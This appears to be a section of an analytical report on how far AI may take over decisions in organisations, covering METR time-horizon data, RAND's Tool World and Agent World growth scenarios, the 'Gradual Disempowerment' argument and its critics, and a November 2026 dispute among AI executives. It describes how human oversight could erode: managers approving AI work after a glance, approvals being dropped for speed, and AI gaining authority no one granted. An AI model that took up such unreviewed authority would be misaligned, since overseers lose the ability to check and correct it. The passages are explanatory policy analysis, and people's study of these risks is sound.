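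The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under each treatment of uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true value of a 27-hour horizon between 12 and 62 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size amounts to about four months of progress, so it has little effect on a forecast for 2030.

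A larger doubt is whether the benchmark tasks resemble ordinary work. The 46% success rate that OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks in October suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours on work the company wanted done. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company records with horizons inferred from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of success, since a program can pass a test and still be unsuitable for a company's own systems.

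METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Ability and permission

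Even a perfect measure of an AI's ability wouldn't show how much it is allowed to decide. In the 1990s, the Dutch fines agency gave software full authority over speeding fines, which involved comparing a speed with a limit, a task that takes a person a few seconds. In the Utah trial, a prescription renewal takes about two minutes, but doctors spent months approving every one that the AI proposed. A coding agent may do work that would take a person several days and then have to wait for a colleague to merge it.

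In each case an organisation or a legislature granted or withheld the permission. It could consider how often the AI was wrong, whether it could undo a mistake, who would bear the loss, and whether the law required a person, none of which depends on how long the task takes.

As AI takes on longer tasks, it can still gain real authority that no one granted it. A clerk can reread a plumber's report in a few minutes. A manager who receives work that would have taken a person 27 hours may need most of a day to check it properly, and she probably gave it to an AI because she didn't have the time. She may therefore approve the work after a glance, even though she can reject it.

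### Whether organisations set the pace

The fastest forecasts assume that AI will soon speed up its own development. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means that AI automates research into AI. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, but he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

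In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast society changes. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. Enthusiasts who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle score high only on potential, while people who want technology to fit existing professions and rules score high only on obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues want to score high on both.

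Their example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They regard this as the start of the analysis, and then ask whether researchers and regulators can make trials faster. Similarly, a manager at the insurer could treat the approval step as fixed or ask what evidence would justify replacing it with a daily sample.

Kapoor and colleagues also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own tests, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. METR's results on judgement support the same conclusion. But many of the decisions that organisations automate, such as those on mortgages and speeding fines, are far from open-ended, so this gap protects strategy and research jobs more than claims-handling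 jobs.

Past cases offer some support for the view that organisations adopt automation slowly. American mortgage lenders took most of a decade to adopt automated underwriting, and the Dutch grants office took about 30 years to automate its decisions. But Amazon's buyers lost most of their discretion in about three years, and agents may spread faster than earlier systems because they depend less on standardised information.

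Kapoor and colleagues attach no date or percentage to their prediction, so it is no easier to check than Gartner's. Researchers could test it by comparing insurers that have access to the same AI. If organisations determine how fast automatic decision-making spreads, the share of claims settled without a clerk should differ widely between insurers for years. If AI capabilities determine it, most insurers should raise that share soon after each better model appears.

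Economists at Anthropic have also built adoption into their scenarios. Anton Korinek, who leads this research, told NPR that amazing AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026)). Visitors to the company's *What will our economic future look like?* can enter their own assumptions about AI and see what its model implies for the American economy. In the middle scenario, AI does half of all knowledge work by 2030, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*. That share does not show who makes the decisions, since an AI could draft every letter at the insurer while clerks made every decision.

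### RAND's two worlds

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2025) models a whole economy under two extremes. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can replace workers and researchers completely, and anyone with enough computing power can run more agents.

The difference matters most for research. In the growth theory that Sytsma uses, new ideas make an economy more productive, and their number depends on how many researchers there are. The human population limits the number of researchers in Tool World, whereas in Agent World companies can add researchers by adding computers.

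Sytsma simulated the period from 2025 to 2045 many times, varying the model's assumptions at random. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's. A lead of 2.6 points a year would make it only about two-thirds larger after 20 years, so a minority of runs with explosive growth probably account for much of the 3.6-fold difference. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

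Sytsma says the scenarios aren't predictions. Agent World assumes that developers have made AI safe, and that companies adopt it without major transition costs or policy constraints. He also calls the main result unsurprising, since he defined Tool World as the one limited by the human population. The model is more useful for showing how much growth a society would lose by choosing Tool World. By his estimate, a society that did so until 2045 would need benefits such as safety or stability worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the loss.

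Tool World and Agent World don't correspond to on-request and continuous AI. Tool World excludes the replacement of workers, but fixed rules replaced workers at the Dutch grants office decades ago. For Agent World, the model includes no assumption about whether anyone approves what agents do. If a person had to approve everything, the number of people would again limit growth, as human attention already limits the output of Anthropic's agents. The fastest growth therefore depends on dropping most approvals, and the model doesn't include the cost of the errors that people would have caught.

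### Fourteen years of patents

*The Evolution of the Organizational Decision Making Process* (Mayer, Prediger and colleagues, 2025) makes a more cautious forecast, predicting that AI will increasingly assist people at every step of a decision. It divides a decision into seven steps: understanding the problem, searching for information, defining the alternatives, screening them, evaluating them, deciding, and getting authorisation to carry the decision out. The paper reviews academic and business publications and analyses 14 years of patents on AI for supporting decisions.

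Their method makes this answer more likely, because a search for patents on decision support will mostly find systems that help a person decide. It would miss a company that automated its decisions and kept the program secret. Patents also record what inventors hope to sell, which may differ from what managers use.

Mayer and colleagues study strategic decisions that senior managers make in groups under great uncertainty, such as whether to enter a new market. Such decisions are rare and their results take years to appear, so a company has little data on whether an AI makes them well. The forecast may therefore be right about strategic decisions but wrong about claims handling. Directors could consult an AI about strategy while another AI in the same company settles claims without a clerk opening them.

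The paper's literature search ended in September 2024, when the longest time horizons were under an hour. It cites research showing that even then, in most of the recent publications on decision support, the AI did most of the work and people mainly monitored it.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Sytsma leaves aside what would happen to people's influence in a world that no longer needed their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society through many small and individually sensible steps, even if no AI ever seized power. Their argument has six claims:

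1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them on course through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also have to serve people because they depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, people's influence weakens in both respects.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
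5. Trouble spreads between systems, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to influence outcomes or even to secure what they need to live.

Much of the argument depends on the second claim. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies serve ordinary people because those people have money, mostly from doing work that companies need. Governments likewise depend on citizens who earn and pay taxes. If a state got most of its revenue from taxing the profits of AI companies, it would lose less when its citizens went on strike or moved abroad, and would have less reason to listen to them.

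Competition drives the process in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. AI can also work around the clock, and a company can copy it cheaply, while a new expert takes years to train. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers even more reason to use AI.

Economic disempowerment by AI could take two forms. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer, perhaps through shares or government payments, while AI makes a growing share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

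The claim about competition is the easiest to test now, and it holds more strongly in some industries than in others. An insurer could keep its clerks for years without losing many customers, because their checks add so little to the cost of a claim, while a trading firm that kept human approval for each order would fail quickly. Automatic decision-making may therefore start with fast, inexpensive decisions and stall elsewhere, at least until clerks cost much more than the AI or customers stop caring whether a person was involved.

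Human participation doesn't always protect people. In Robodebt's manual stage, officials applied the same averaging rule that the software later used. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that human-run societies have done terrible things, but argue that such societies eventually collapse if they fail to meet people's basic needs. That limit would not apply to a society that didn't depend on human labour.

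### Resistance and lost capacity

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this sequence is unlikely to unfold as described. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main force and society as something it acts on. In their account, the feedback loops all make matters worse, and people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects conflict, and compares technology to an open door that people can decline to walk through.

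Jedlička lists social processes that could change the course of events. Some people may organise against AI and others in its defence. Countries may adopt it at different speeds or lock themselves into different systems. Some people may become attached to AI, while others resist it because they feel it threatens their freedom. Expectations also matter, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause the run that ruins it. He calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity", which the prospect of very powerful AI could cause before such AI exists.

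Some employees already show this resistance on a small scale when they hide how much time AI saves them or hesitate to help automate their own jobs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates part of the objection. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation, but expect them to become less effective, because an employer with AI workers can wait out a strike. They also consider whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore about when people organise. They have the leverage that Jedlička describes while employers and governments still need them, but may have very little once AI has replaced most of them.

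*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how people might lose the chance to resist. In its scenario, a government uses highly capable AI to allocate resources. Officials focus on visible crises and see human deliberation as a burden, so they bypass it more often. People then get less practice at judging policy, which makes bypassing deliberation look more reasonable the next time. Elections continue and representatives approve the AI's recommendations, but people keep only formal authority.

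In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. This takes 25 to 35 years if people have ways to contest decisions and some attention is reserved for important problems. These figures come from equations he chose to represent the argument, so they illustrate how the process could work but don't predict when it would happen. The claim about lost practice has some experimental support, since people using the flight simulator monitored the automation better after briefly doing the job themselves.

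As a remedy, he would require people to deliberate on certain major decisions even where an AI would choose better, because the ability to deliberate fades without use. Few companies would do this voluntarily if their competitors didn't have to, so it would probably need a law.

### The dispute of November 2026

A quarrel among the leaders of AI companies brought these questions into the news in late November. Citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios) that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. According to these sources, the employees reason by analogy with self-driving cars that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths.

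Mills also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rivals disagreed without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

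Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposed letting AI govern but thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He accused his rivals of repeating "slogans" about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that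 Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

All these executives sell AI, and Anthropic had gone public the week before. Amodei's test is still good, because customers can see what a product does by default. It also applies to Anthropic, whose coding agent, by default, no longer asks users to approve most actions.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Wang and Altman were defending people's control over society as a whole, which Amodei also says he wants to keep. Neither quoted statement rules out an AI that settles insurance claims by itself. The distinction between governing and doing a task is hardest to apply in a public agency. Reviewing one person's benefits seems to be a task, but an AI that applies a vague standing instruction to a million people comes close to governing them.
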